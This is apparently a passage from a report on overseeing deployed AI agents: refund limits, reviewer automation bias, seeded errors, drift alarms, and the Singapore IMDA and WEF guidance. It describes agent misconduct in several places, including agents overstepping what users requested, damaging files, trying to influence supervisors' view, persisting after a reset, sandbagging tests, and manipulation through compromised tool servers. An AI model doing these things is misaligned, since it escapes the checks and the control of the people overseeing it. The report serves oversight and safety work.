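
Suppose the shop has raised the agent's refund limit to $50, and the agent has since paid 10,000 refunds that staff recorded as correct. A manager cites this record as a reason to raise the limit to $5,000.

The agent's live record looks suspiciously good compared with its test results. The agent makes an unauthorised refund in about 2% of scenarios in the shop's evaluation suite. If live requests resembled these scenarios, 10,000 refunds would include at least 200 unauthorised ones. Either live requests are much easier than the test scenarios or staff are missing mistakes, and the shop needs to find out which.

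If the record is accurate, the rule of three puts the error rate for refunds under $50 below 0.03%. If the same rate applied to refunds of $5,000, the average loss would be at most $1.50 per refund, which the shop would accept. But the record contains no refunds above $50. Expensive goods may involve warranties, serial numbers and partial refunds that the agent has never dealt with. They also attract a different kind of fraud, since somebody who would not forge a receipt for $50 might do so for $5,000. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues would give the old record some credit if the shop had good reason to think that large claims were no riskier, but here it has good reason to think they are riskier.

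The shop could collect relevant evidence by having the agent recommend a decision on each large claim while staff make the decision. If it receives five such claims a day and the agent's recommendations are all correct, after 60 days and 300 claims the upper bound on the error rate would be 1%, and the average loss could still be as high as $50 per refund. Reducing the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 correct recommendations and about 20 months, by which time the provider may well have replaced the model. If staff need ten minutes per claim, checking all of them takes less than an hour a day. The shop should keep checking every large claim. The 10,000 small refunds are a reason to let the agent continue paying up to $50 without approval, and perhaps to try $100 with staff reviewing a sample.

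### When the reviewers drift

The people supervising an agent can change as well. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, can grow as reviewers get used to an agent that is usually right. Two possible signs are faster approvals and a falling override rate, which is the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change. But both would also appear if the agent had improved and staff had become quicker at recognising routine cases.

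The ambiguity is clear from the formula for the override rate:

*o* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct proposals that they override by mistake. Suppose *f* is zero and the shop's override rate falls from 4% to 1%. At least two explanations fit:

| | At the start | If the agent improved | If the reviewers drifted |
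|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong | 5% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Override rate | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistakes that get through, per 1,000 proposals | 10 | 2.5 | 40 |

A manager who looked only at the override rate might remove the approval step in both cases. If the reviewers have drifted, the agent is as unreliable as it was at the start, and four times as many of its mistakes are getting through. Makers of self-driving cars face a similar problem with takeovers by human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that safety claims should not be based on extrapolating the trend in these takeovers.

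Seeded errors can separate the two explanations. The shop puts proposals it knows are wrong into the reviewers' queue, blocks the payments they would trigger, and counts how many of these proposals the reviewers reject. With 50 seeded errors, a catch rate of 80% would mean about 40 rejections and a rate of 20% about 10, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The shop can then estimate the agent's error rate by dividing the override rate by the catch rate, as long as reviewers rarely override correct proposals.

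The seeded errors have to be about as hard to spot as the agent's real ones, or the estimate will be wrong. Past mistakes with the details changed work well. The shop should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not which cases are seeded. Seeding also makes approval times more useful, because a reviewer who accepts a seeded error in three seconds has almost certainly not opened the order.

### Field data and experiments on human review

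The most detailed field data come from Anthropic's study of its own users between late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when necessary.

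That is plausible, but the study doesn't show that the interruptions prevented harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and in another 17% of cases they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning, so the figures may partly reflect who stayed.

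In Anthropic's wider API data, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Claude classified these calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how well people review commands. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands instead of a person, blocked 89% of the same commands.

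The result is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous actions without noticing, but it may exaggerate how often they do so at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Its data from real use do give the result some support. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and some of the rejected plans must be matters of taste, but the gap suggests that reviewers think harder about a few important decisions than about a long series of small ones.

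Reviewers' own accounts of their attention are less informative. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they paid close attention to permissions. One interviewee said they worried about permission requests at first, then got used to seeing similar ones.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed every action and allowed 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage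 points fewer of the excessive actions than the first group.

Yan defines overreach strictly, including even phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group allowed and many users would welcome. Without the phone call, the group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%, which is still high when the other actions include reading private messages and posting the user's travel plans publicly. The comparison between groups is less certain because Yan recruited some participants only for the group that set rules, so assignment was not fully random.

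Poor review has also contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear, for example because it named a script without showing what it would do. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is compared with manual approval. They do suggest that the shop should show reviewers the refund amount, the reason for it and the customer's recent refunds, not just a request to approve a payment.

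### Lowering and raising permissions

Like the hard stop in the rollout rule, smaller reductions in an agent's permissions should not have to wait for a person. If an alarm sounds at midnight and staff arrive at nine, an agent that receives 2,000 requests spread evenly over the day will have handled 750 more by then. An unnecessary reduction causes some delay and takes staff time, but failing to make a necessary one could lose the shop money it never recovers.

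Increases in an agent's authority should require a human decision, partly because an unjustified increase can do more damage than an unjustified reduction. A program also can't easily judge whether $5,000 refunds resemble $50 ones, or whether staff could reverse a new kind of mistake. And if good results automatically increased the agent's authority, so would anything that made the results look better, including a lenient judge, a leaked test or inattentive reviewers.

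Claude Code already reduces an agent's autonomy automatically in some cases. If the classifier in auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. This makes sense if the interruption gets the user's attention, but Anthropic's experiment shows that manual approval can offer little protection. For the refund agent, lowering the payment limit would be safer than sending more approval requests to tired reviewers.

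The reduction also has to apply to actions already under way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes giving each set of permissions a version number and attaching that number to every approved action. If the shop cuts the limit from $50 to $20 while a $45 refund is waiting in a queue, the payment system rejects the refund because its version number is outdated. The mechanism has worked in one artificial setting, a simulated trading broker.

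Shajari would also let permissions recover automatically when the evidence for them is restored, up to a ceiling set by a person. This is a reasonable exception when the cause of the reduction was outside the agent. If the limit fell because the order database was down, the shop could safely restore the limit once the database was working. If the agent's behaviour changed, a person should decide whether to restore the limit, because automatic recovery would have the same flaw as repeating a failed test until the agent passes.

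The main drawback of this asymmetry is that false alarms create work. Ten charts like the CUSUM for unauthorised refunds could together raise a false alarm about every 90 weeks. If each alarm sent all 2,000 daily requests back to staff, at five minutes per request, the shop would need more than 20 extra people at once. If each alarm only lowered the limit to $20, and one request in ten was above that, two people could handle the extra work. The Singapore Consensus describes a similar "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by slowing an agent's tool calls and shuts the agent down only in critical cases.

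Another problem is that permissions may fall quickly and then stay low because nobody has time to review them. People could exploit this by submitting strange requests to trigger an alarm and slow the shop down. A deadline for each review, such as the rollout rule's two-week limit on holds, would limit the delay. But a busy manager can approve an increase in permissions without checking it carefully, just as a reviewer can with a refund. The shop could require the manager to record which new actions the increase allows, what evidence covers them, and how many seeded errors the reviewers caught that month.

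## What Singapore and the World Economic Forum recommend

Two sets of voluntary guidance cover much of what the invented shop has had to work out for itself. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital economy, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Capgemini wrote a paper on principles, *AI Agents in Action* (2025), and a practical playbook with the same main title (2026). IMDA cites the 2025 paper for its distinction between autonomy and authority, and the playbook cites IMDA's framework.

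### Singapore's framework

IMDA released the first version of its framework on 22 January 2026. It published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework's advice has four parts: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Most of the advice on drift is in the part on technical controls. Version 1.5 added a process for reviewing changes and ways to check that human reviewers are still paying attention.

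IMDA recommends testing an agent continuously after deployment because its behaviour may change as it adapts to real conditions. Systems with several agents may also fail in ways that appear only over time. The tests are meant partly to detect "model drift", which IMDA doesn't define. It also advises organisations to test the agent several times before deployment, checking whether it completes its tasks, follows policy, calls the right tools and copes with errors. IMDA calls this testing a useful baseline, but it doesn't tell organisations to store the results with the exact configuration or to rerun the same scenarios later. Without those steps, the baseline is of little use for detecting drift.

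Where possible, IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to instructions in a prompt. In May 2026 it applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. It advised enforcing human approval through system controls, since an agent can bypass or "forget" a prompt. It also advised attempting forbidden actions before release to check that the limits work. Enforced limits, such as the refund limit in the shop's payment system, still hold if the agent drifts.

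### GovTech's phased rollout

IMDA recommends releasing an agent gradually, and suggests starting with trained or experienced users, a short list of secure tools, or low-risk internal systems. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, did all three when it introduced coding assistants, which are agents that write and edit software.

GovTech gave its staff the assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. It first tested for common failures and attacks, including invented information, manipulation of the agent and compromised MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools and data, so a compromised server could steal data or feed the agent harmful instructions.

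In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the assistants, because they were a small group that the agency could train. The assistants could plan and carry out tasks in a developer's own working environment but could not connect to MCP servers. Developers could use them only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had limited access to data.

During that phase, GovTech prepared the controls for the next one. It began setting up central logging and monitoring, and tried out a procedure for connecting to approved MCP servers from a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from affecting other systems. It also had people attack the safeguards to check whether they worked.

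The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case. GovTech plans to extend the assistants to developers in other government agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. It will also widen access to MCP servers, first for GovTech developers and then gradually for the rest of government. Access will start with the design tool Figma, and services such as the code host GitLab will follow depending on demand and risk.

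GovTech used what it learned in the first phase to adjust its plans. It fixed problems with network settings. To reduce approval requests, it let developers choose sandboxes built into the operating system, where an agent can run some commands without asking. It also simplified the MCP procedure, which had required developers to maintain complex software environments on their own machines.

The sandboxes seem a sensible response to reviewer fatigue, given how many people approved an obviously dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Because GovTech's developers get MCP access first, developers elsewhere don't have to receive the assistants and the outside tools at the same time. If problems appear, GovTech will have fewer possible causes to check.

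The case is good evidence that a government agency can introduce agents in phases and learn from the early ones, but much weaker evidence about drift. The published account gives no error rate, user numbers or incident counts, and no standard for moving from the first phase to the second. GovTech also chose its early users by employer rather than at random, so it has no comparison group like the one in a canary release. If errors rise as other agencies join, the assistants may have changed, or the new developers may be doing different work. GovTech could tell these explanations apart by running a fixed set of programming tasks throughout both phases.

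### Alerts and interventions

Once an agent is live, IMDA recommends logging what it does, with priority for risky actions such as payments, and raising alerts in three ways:

- **Programmed thresholds.** An alert goes off when the agent attempts unauthorised access, for example, or calls a tool too many times within a set period.
- **Anomaly detection.** Statistical or machine-learning methods look for unusual patterns in the agent's activity.
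- **Monitoring agents.** Another agent watches in real time and flags anything inconsistent.

The response should depend on how serious the alert is. Staff can review minor alerts at a scheduled time, while a more serious one may justify halting the agent until somebody has reviewed it. For a catastrophic failure, IMDA suggests shutting the agent down and using a fallback. The refund shop might wait until a weekly review to check a payment that has no recorded reason, stop all payments if the agent tries to exceed its limit, and return every request to staff if an attacker takes control of the agent.

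Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, applies a similar idea to single commands. A user can permanently approve a kind of command, such as one that downloads documentation. If a later command of that kind looks suspicious, for example because it also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

These alerts are better at catching unusual events than gradual drift. If the refund agent's rate of unauthorised refunds rises from 2% to 4% at full traffic, it makes 40 more of them a day, but each may be an ordinary $15 refund to a real customer, made with a tool the agent is allowed to use. A threshold on single actions would not detect them, and anomaly detection might not either, especially if it uses a rolling baseline. A monitoring agent might flag some of the refunds as mistakes, but it can drift like any other LLM judge. The shop would still need to count failures over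 time, with a method such as CUSUM.

Logs also help find the cause of a failure. IMDA advises recording the agent's conversations with users, its tool calls and its reasoning separately. In tests by Google and several Singapore government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes treated these details as relevant, or assumed that it had to pass on everything it had received. This suggested specific instructions to add to its prompt. IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's stated reasoning may not be the real reason for its actions, so the testers would need to rerun the test to confirm that such a change worked.

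### Reviewing changes

IMDA recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a review of an agent. Its framework lists four kinds of trigger, shown here with examples from the invented shop.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A model update or a modified tool | The provider announces a new model version |
| Environmental | A shift in the agent's field or the business | The shop begins to sell expensive electronics |
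| Performance | Anomalous behaviour or worse results | The CUSUM for unauthorised refunds reaches 5 |
| Regulatory | New compliance requirements | A new law lengthens the minimum return period |

The depth of the review depends on the risk. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may need only a light review. Material changes, such as a model update or an adjustment to the agent's autonomy, may need a full governance review. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment.

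Treating prompt refinements as minor is risky. Anthropic's 100-word limit was a single line in Claude Code's system prompt, yet it measurably lowered quality. IMDA itself warns that small modifications can have larger effects as a system becomes more complex. An organisation can't know that a prompt change is minor until it has measured the effect, so the shop should run its evaluation suite after every prompt change and use the results to decide how much review is necessary.

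A silent update would not set off the technical trigger, so only the performance trigger is likely to catch it. But IMDA does not specify how much results must worsen, or how long the decline must last, before a review should begin.

### Checking the reviewers

IMDA also recommends checking the people who approve an agent's actions. It suggests tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate or very short response times may mean they are approving without thinking. As shown earlier, these figures could also mean the agent has improved.

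IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', which partly avoids this problem. If the shop distributes proposals at random, all its reviewers should see about the same share of mistakes. If one reviewer then overrides 10 of 1,000 proposals while each colleague overrides about 40, the agent's quality can't explain the gap. But the comparison would not reveal that the whole team had become careless.

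The World Economic Forum's playbook recommends regular calibration exercises with cases whose correct answers are already known, which work like the seeded errors described earlier. It also suggests rotating reviewers and setting time limits for escalation that match the agent's speed. The shop could use IMDA's measures as a low-effort warning and a calibration exercise to find the cause.

### How companies have applied Singapore's advice

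IMDA's framework includes more than a dozen case studies. In one, the automation company Dayos uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how harmful a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

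A reviewer regularly audits a sample of the requests that Dayos's agent handles alone. These audits could become a good test for drift if the company scored them the same way each time and charted the error rate. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year on software licences but gives no error rate.

The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency, with stricter review at each level. It will not enable the higher levels until it has software that enforces its policies while the agents run. At PwC Singapore, the team that built a report-writing system also watches for changes in the underlying models, so the system's users don't have to.

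City Developments, a property company, had the consultancy Knovel test whether its agent would disclose information to employees who were not authorised to see it. Knovel logged into seven user accounts and asked questions that gradually moved into areas each account could not access. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The company could repeat the test after each model update to see whether the access limits still hold, although the case study does not report that it has.

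IMDA's framework has no separate rules for financial companies, although its acknowledgements include the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator. Its banking example is Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, where agents draft memos on the source of a customer's wealth. The agents act only when a predefined workflow calls them, and people make every decision about credit, risk and whether to accept a customer. This keeps the agents' authority low however good their record becomes. Even with the agents' permissions unchanged, drift could let mistakes through if the drafts slowly became less complete while reviewers came to trust them more.

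### The World Economic Forum's principles

The World Economic Forum's 2025 paper lists behavioural drift among the risks that ordinary software governance cannot manage. It recommends testing agents in realistic conditions, measuring several kinds of success, and "temporal and behavioural monitoring". Such monitoring tracks performance over time to find regressions, shifts in behaviour and failures to adapt to changing inputs.

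These problems need different tests. If the refund agent begins to fail scenarios that it used to pass, its performance has regressed. If it still makes the right decisions but its replies become curt, its behaviour has shifted without a regression, and the shop will notice only if its suite also scores tone. A failure to adapt is almost the opposite of drift. For example, if the shop extends its return period and the agent keeps applying the old rule, a fixed suite will show no change until someone updates the suite's expected answers.

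The paper also describes a path to full deployment. The provider first checks the agent's basic abilities, such as planning and tool use, and tests it in a sandbox that imitates real tasks. In controlled deployment, the agent joins a real workflow under close monitoring, with safeguards to confirm that its decisions match those of people or established practice. The agent moves to full deployment only after it has proved reliable, with a fallback and defined human oversight in place. The paper does not specify how reliable the agent must be, or which results should move it back to controlled deployment.

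The paper recommends what it calls progressive governance, in which supervision increases with an agent's autonomy, its authority and the complexity of its surroundings. Every agent needs a minimum set of safeguards, including access limited to what its task requires, testing, logging and a plan for people to take over. More powerful agents need more, such as real-time automated monitoring instead of the basic logs that might be enough for a simple agent.

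This is compatible with earned autonomy, in which a reliable agent gets less supervision, if monitoring and prior approval are treated separately. When the refund agent earns a higher limit, staff may stop approving some payments in advance, but the shop should monitor those payments more closely because each mistake costs more. In the paper's example of a personal assistant, permissions also fall when the controls detect an anomaly or a policy breach.

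### The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile

The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook puts these principles into a record called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). The ACAP sets out what an agent may do in one workflow, as distinct from what it is capable of. An agent used in two workflows needs two profiles, so permission to refund customers would not allow the shop's agent to negotiate with suppliers. The last column of the table contains invented entries for the refund agent.

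| Section | What it records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| A: Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, boundaries and owner | Decides refund claims and cannot change customer accounts |
| B: Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | Serves online customers in one country through the order and payment systems |
| C: Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions | Pays up to $50 alone and needs approval for more |
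| D: Controls and enforcement | The technical means of enforcing those limits | The payment system blocks larger refunds that lack approval |
| E: Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The tests required for release and for more authority | 400 scenarios, with a 5-point margin against the original baseline |
| F: Monitoring, incidents and change log | Live data, signs of drift, incidents and versions | A weekly CUSUM for unauthorised refunds, with an alarm at 5 |
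| G: Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Approvals, review dates and reasons for a new approval | The service manager and risk manager sign, and review the profile every six months |

The organisation completes the profile in three phases, each ending with a gate. At the end of the design phase, the deployment owner and the person accountable for risk must approve the agent's proposed authority, the planned controls and the tests it has to pass. In the preparation phase, engineers build the controls and run the tests, and staff rehearse pausing the agent, removing its access and reversing its work. The agent can go live once it meets its test thresholds and the required people have signed. The third phase lasts as long as the agent is in use, and its gate requires up-to-date records, scheduled reviews and a new approval when conditions change.

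The Forum recommends considering usefulness and cost as well as safety at promotion gates, since a safe agent may still be too expensive to run. It advises expanding an agent's autonomy or authority only when test evidence supports the change and monitoring shows that the agent is stable in real use. The stability requirement would have kept the shop from promoting its agent while unauthorised refunds were rising, even though their rate was still acceptable.

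After release, the playbook recommends repeating the baseline test suite at set intervals to detect regressions and compare results over time. It also recommends adding difficult cases from real use. The shop should report results on these cases separately from those on its original 400 scenarios, so that lower scores on harder cases are not mistaken for a decline in the agent. IMDA advises using monitoring results in both training data and evaluations. This could put test cases into the training data, so the shop should first decide which cases to use for training and which for evaluation.

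Under the Forum's playbook, an agent needs a new approval, called re-authorization, when its scope, authority, context or level of risk changes. A table in the appendix adds new tools, incidents and drift to this list. Including drift matters because an agent can change while its formal scope and authority stay the same. After the review, the organisation can confirm the agent's authority, reduce it or add controls.

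Some signs call for immediate containment instead of an ordinary review. They include an agent collecting unusual amounts of data or login details, trying to influence what its supervisors see, persisting after a reset, and deliberately doing badly in tests. For the refund shop, any of these would call for a hard stop like the one in its rollout rule, even if the agent's error rate were still low.

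The Forum also notes that many of an organisation's agents may share one model, so a single flaw can affect all of them. If the shop used the same hosted model for refunds and product questions, an alarm about refunds would be a reason to rerun the tests for both. The shop would need to test each complete agent, since their prompts, tools and memory differ. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) similarly advises organisations to evaluate security across the whole system, not only in the model.

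### Where the recommendations differ

IMDA's framework is more specific than the playbook about what to do when an alert goes off, but less specific about who may give an agent more authority.

| Question | IMDA | World Economic Forum's playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | As an example, senior leaders set the permitted uses and product teams manage testing and phased rollouts | The accountable risk owner approves the agent's first authority and any increase |
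| What triggers a review? | Technical, environmental, performance and regulatory changes | Scheduled dates, incidents, drift, and changes in scope, context, tools, authority or risk |
| How does authority grow? | The organisation adds users, tools or systems gradually, and greater autonomy may need a full review | The agent passes a promotion gate and the responsible people sign a new approval |
| How does authority shrink? | Alerts can halt or shut down the agent, and the system refuses actions when nobody can approve them | Staff can pause the agent or revoke its access, and record lasting reductions as controlled changes |
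| What repeated testing is required? | Continuous testing, with no set method | The baseline suite, at intervals the organisation chooses |

Naming a separate risk owner helps because the manager who runs the refund service gains from a higher limit, which lowers staffing costs, and may accept weak evidence too readily. The risk owner has less reason to do so. The playbook also tells organisations to decide in advance who will settle disagreements between the person running the agent and the risk owner.

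Both sets of recommendations allow an agent's authority to be reduced quickly but require more deliberation before it is increased. IMDA would let an alert stop the agent before human review, and the Forum supports automated monitoring that can trigger an intervention when an action is high-stakes or irreversible. This is close to the approach recommended for the shop, although neither organisation makes it a general rule.

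IMDA's framework and the playbook differ in practice when the refund agent's results are acceptable but getting worse. Under the framework, the decline could trigger a review, but there is no rule on whether the rollout should continue in the meantime. Under the playbook, the lack of stability would block a promotion and the drift would require a new approval. In both cases, the shop would first have to decide what counts as a decline.

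### Objections and evidence of use

Neither IMDA's framework nor the playbook specifies a statistical test, a sample size or a numerical threshold for drift, so an organisation could follow the advice and still be unable to detect a serious change. For example, a company might repeat its baseline suite, as the Forum recommends, by running the same 20 scenarios every month. If chance changes the result of 12.5% of them between rounds, the formula used earlier implies that the company could reliably detect only a fall of roughly 22 percentage points or more. It would miss most of the drift that matters.

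A single threshold would not suit everyone, because an error rate that is tolerable for password resets could be disastrous for medical decisions, and agents differ greatly in how much their results vary by chance. IMDA or the Forum could still ask each organisation to calculate its own figures. An ACAP could require figures for the smallest decline that the test suite can reliably detect, the expected rate of false alarms and the likely detection delay. These would fit naturally in Sections E and F, and a reviewer could then judge whether a stable result was meaningful.

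A small company might also object to the paperwork. The ACAP has seven sections, and the playbook assigns separate work to operators, risk owners, subject experts, engineers and supervisors. The Forum recommends matching the amount of detail to the risk and estimating an agent's benefits beforehand, so that an organisation can weigh them against the cost of governing it. That seems reasonable for a low-risk agent. But in a shop with three employees, the person who wants a higher refund limit may also be the one who approves it, so an outside reviewer would be useful before a large increase.

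There is still little evidence that these recommendations improve safety. IMDA's case studies are mostly companies' accounts of their own systems, and none describes an agent that drifted or a rollout reversed because test results got worse. The World Economic Forum based its playbook on workshops and interviews, and the playbook includes no completed ACAP from a real deployment. The Forum calls the model an early contribution and expects to revise it as the technology develops or failures expose gaps. More convincing evidence would include an organisation's original baseline, each later alarm, and what the organisation found when it investigated. GovTech is well placed to collect this evidence because it is already introducing its assistants in phases and building central logs of their activity.
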